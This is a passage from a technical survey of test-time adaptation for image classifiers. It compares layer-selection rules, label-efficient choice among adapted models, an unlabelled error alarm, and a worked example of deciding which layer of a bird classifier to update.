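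A concept's meaning can change even when the rule that defines it stays the same. If a laboratory changes its instruments and all cholesterol readings rise by 10%, "high cholesterol" will include healthier patients than before. Cho and colleagues assume that the inputs keep the same definitions. They also say that images may need other kinds of concepts, since no simple threshold on pixels defines "water".

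| Method | What stays fixed | What changes | Data needed | Most suitable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (He et al.) | both layers | one multiplier per concept | source statistics and a few labelled target images per class | a few concepts become unreliable |
| CUDA | list of concepts | concept encoder and class predictor | source images with class and concept labels, unlabelled target images | appearance changes, concepts mostly do not |
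| Tree of Concepts | rules defining the concepts | concept predictor and final layer | labelled data from each new group and stored old examples | concepts predict the outcome differently |

### Choosing a layer by its gradient

The last column of this table is useful only to someone who knows what has changed. Lee and colleagues, who retrained networks one block at a time, also tested a rule for choosing layers automatically. Auto-RGN computes the relative gradient norm of each set of parameters θ,

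RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where g is the gradient of the loss. It rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. The idea is that a layer with a large gradient for its size has more to learn from the new data.

With labelled target images, Auto-RGN did as well as updating all layers, or up to 1.8 points better, on seven datasets. It made no difference on Waterbirds or CelebA, the two datasets with misleading correlations, where updating only the last layer had gained 1.9 and 4.0 points.

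Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) tested the rule without labels in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*. The table gives average percentage accuracy across four datasets with changes in style, source or location.

| Network and loss | No adaptation | All layers | Auto-RGN | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pseudo-labels | 64.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-18, SHOT | 64.8 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
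| ResNet-50, pseudo-labels | 67.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-50, SHOT | 67.9 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 69.2 |

Auto-RGN always beat updating every layer, but in three of the four rows it was worse than no adaptation. Without true labels, then, it limits the damage but does not reliably produce a gain. Sahoo and colleagues also found that the best block could change with the loss, even for the same shift, so no rule based only on the type of shift could be right every time.

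GALA updates the layer whose proposed step aligns best with its recent movement, and skips the update if no layer aligns well enough. This filters out erratic gradients. It would not filter out consistent mistakes, such as a pseudo-labeller labelling nearly every forest duck as a landbird, because these push the parameters in the same direction each time.

Nobody appears to have tested Auto-RGN on a concept-based classifier, but the earlier example with four features shows what it would do. That model has one class score, with weights w = (2, 1). For a single image, the ratio between the two layers' relative gradient norms is

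RGN_C / RGN_w = ‖w‖² ‖φ(x)‖ / (‖C‖ ‖Cφ(x)‖)

The prediction error multiplies both gradients and cancels in their ratio, so a wrong pseudo-label can't change which layer ranks higher. When noise moves the information into directions the concept vectors don't cover, Cφ(x) is zero and only the concept layer has a gradient, so the rule correctly chooses that layer. But on swapped backgrounds the ratio is 3.5, and the rule still favours the concept layer, although reweighting the final layer is the faithful repair.

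The ratio also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the concept vectors and halving the weights leaves every prediction the same but lowers the ratio to 0.22, so the rule now favours the final layer.

In a real batch, pseudo-labels can also distort the gradients by giving some images too little influence. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that confident pseudo-labels produced much smaller gradients than true labels on images the model had probably misclassified. If the model gives a wrong class 91% probability and uses it as the pseudo-label, the error in the cross-entropy gradient is 0.09. With the true label it would be 0.91, so the image that most needs correcting contributes about a tenth of what it should.

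### Using a few true labels to choose among predictions

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PORTAL, which compares candidate models' finished predictions instead of gradients. The candidates might be the unchanged model and several adapted versions. Each predicts the whole batch before PORTAL obtains any labels, so one label tests all of them. PORTAL then uses the candidate with the highest estimated accuracy on the rest of the batch.

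Labeling an image on which all the candidates agree does not show which is better. PORTAL groups images by the pattern of predictions, such as "the first candidate says dog and the second says horse", and estimates how often each class is correct within each group. It then picks the label expected to improve the choice of candidate most, and stops when the remaining labels could not change which candidate is ahead or when the possible gain is too small to justify more labeling. In a test with four candidates on PACS, this took 140 labels, while waiting for high confidence took 393 and gave almost the same accuracy.

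On PACS, one candidate recomputed the network's normalisation statistics for each batch and averaged its predictions for an image and its mirror image. It worked well when images arrived in mixed order, but when they arrived grouped by class its accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model and 51.28% for PORTAL. PORTAL gained only 0.4 points over the unchanged model, so nearly all of its benefit came from rejecting a harmful update. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the same candidate worked well throughout, PORTAL scored 79.26%, compared with 79.65% for always using the candidate.

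Choosing between candidates that perform similarly remains difficult. On images with changed brightness or JPEG compression, 75 labels still left a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse of two candidates. Choosing unusual images to label can make this error more likely, because the worse candidate may score higher on a biased sample. More labels from that sample then only increase confidence in the wrong choice.

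The timing of labels matters too. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) labels one image per batch in at most half of the batches, choosing batches with more confident predictions than usual. Its error on sketches of ImageNet classes was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a method that labels one image in every batch.

### An alarm that needs no target labels

An adapted model can also deteriorate after the choice. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate from unlabelled data when its error has become unacceptable. They call a prediction uncertain if the probability of the winning class is below a threshold, which they set using 1,000 labelled source images. Apart from a correction for sample size, their lower bound for the error is

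share of target images with uncertain predictions − share of source images with uncertain but correct predictions

Suppose 40% of target predictions are uncertain, and 8% of source predictions were uncertain but correct. The target error is then at least 32%. If the source error was at most 15% and the deployer tolerates 5 points more, the alarm goes off. The tests were set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream. That guarantee holds only if uncertain but correct predictions do not become much more common in the target data, which the deployer can't check without labels.

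In the experiments, the alarm went off within 25 steps under severe noise and did not go off on ordinary images. It also detected a collapse in which Tent, with a very high learning rate, gave every image the same class. Uncertainty was a poor signal for T3A and another method that adapts only the last layer. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the way those methods rescale the class templates, and got better results from the distance between an image and its nearest template. CONDA does not rescale its final layer this way, so it may not have this problem.

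The alarm can miss two kinds of failure. The first is confident error, such as when a model classifies a bird on wet tarmac as a waterbird with 91% probability. If most of its mistakes on swapped backgrounds are this confident, few predictions are uncertain and the lower bound stays near zero. The second is failure that begins late, because the method tracks the average error since deployment. If the error is 10% for 100 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average takes another 34 batches to pass a limit of 20%, even if all the labels are known.

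### One decision with 40 labelled photographs

Suppose someone has deployed the bird classifier at a new site and can label only 40 photographs from it. They make two copies of the model and use unlabelled photographs from the site to adapt the concept layer of one and the final layer of the other. They then run the original and both copies on the 40 labelled photographs, which they did not use for adaptation.

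In this invented case, the original classifies 24 photographs correctly, the copy with the new concept layer 26, and the copy with the new final layer 31. Two versions can be compared using the photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good.

| Comparison | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Chance if equally good |
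|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer or no update | 10 | 3 | 9% |
| Concept layer or no update | 6 | 4 | 75% |
| Final layer or concept layer | 8 | 3 | 23% |

The new final layer is the best guess, but its lead over the concept layer could easily be luck. All three versions agree on 23 of the photographs, so more than half of the labels didn't help to choose between them. It would have been better to run all three versions first, then label 40 photographs chosen at random from those on which they disagree. At the same rate of disagreement, that would be as useful for comparing them as labelling about 94 photographs chosen at random. A lead of 10 to 3 would then become about 24 to 7, and the chance of a lead at least that large would be only 0.3% if the two versions were equally accurate.

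Average accuracy may hide harm to one class. If waterbirds are as rare as in the Waterbirds target set, 40 random photographs will include only about nine of them, too few to measure accuracy on that class. The deployer might label more photographs that at least one version of the classifier predicts to be waterbirds, and report accuracy for the two classes separately.

The same photographs can also help show whether the shift has disturbed the concept scores or the final layer uses them wrongly. While labelling the birds, the person can note whether each picture shows water and compare the notes with the original "water" scores. If the predictions are wrong, a good match supports updating the final layer, and a poor match supports updating the concept layer. After updating the concept layer, the person can repeat the comparison to check whether the new "water" scores match the notes at least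 as well as the old ones did.

When neither copy clearly beats the original, keeping the original is safer, because CONDA often lowered accuracy in the outside tests. Any choice also needs new labels from time to time. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the correct classes suddenly reversed. A selector that kept relying on its old labels collected no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight raised it to 67.7%.
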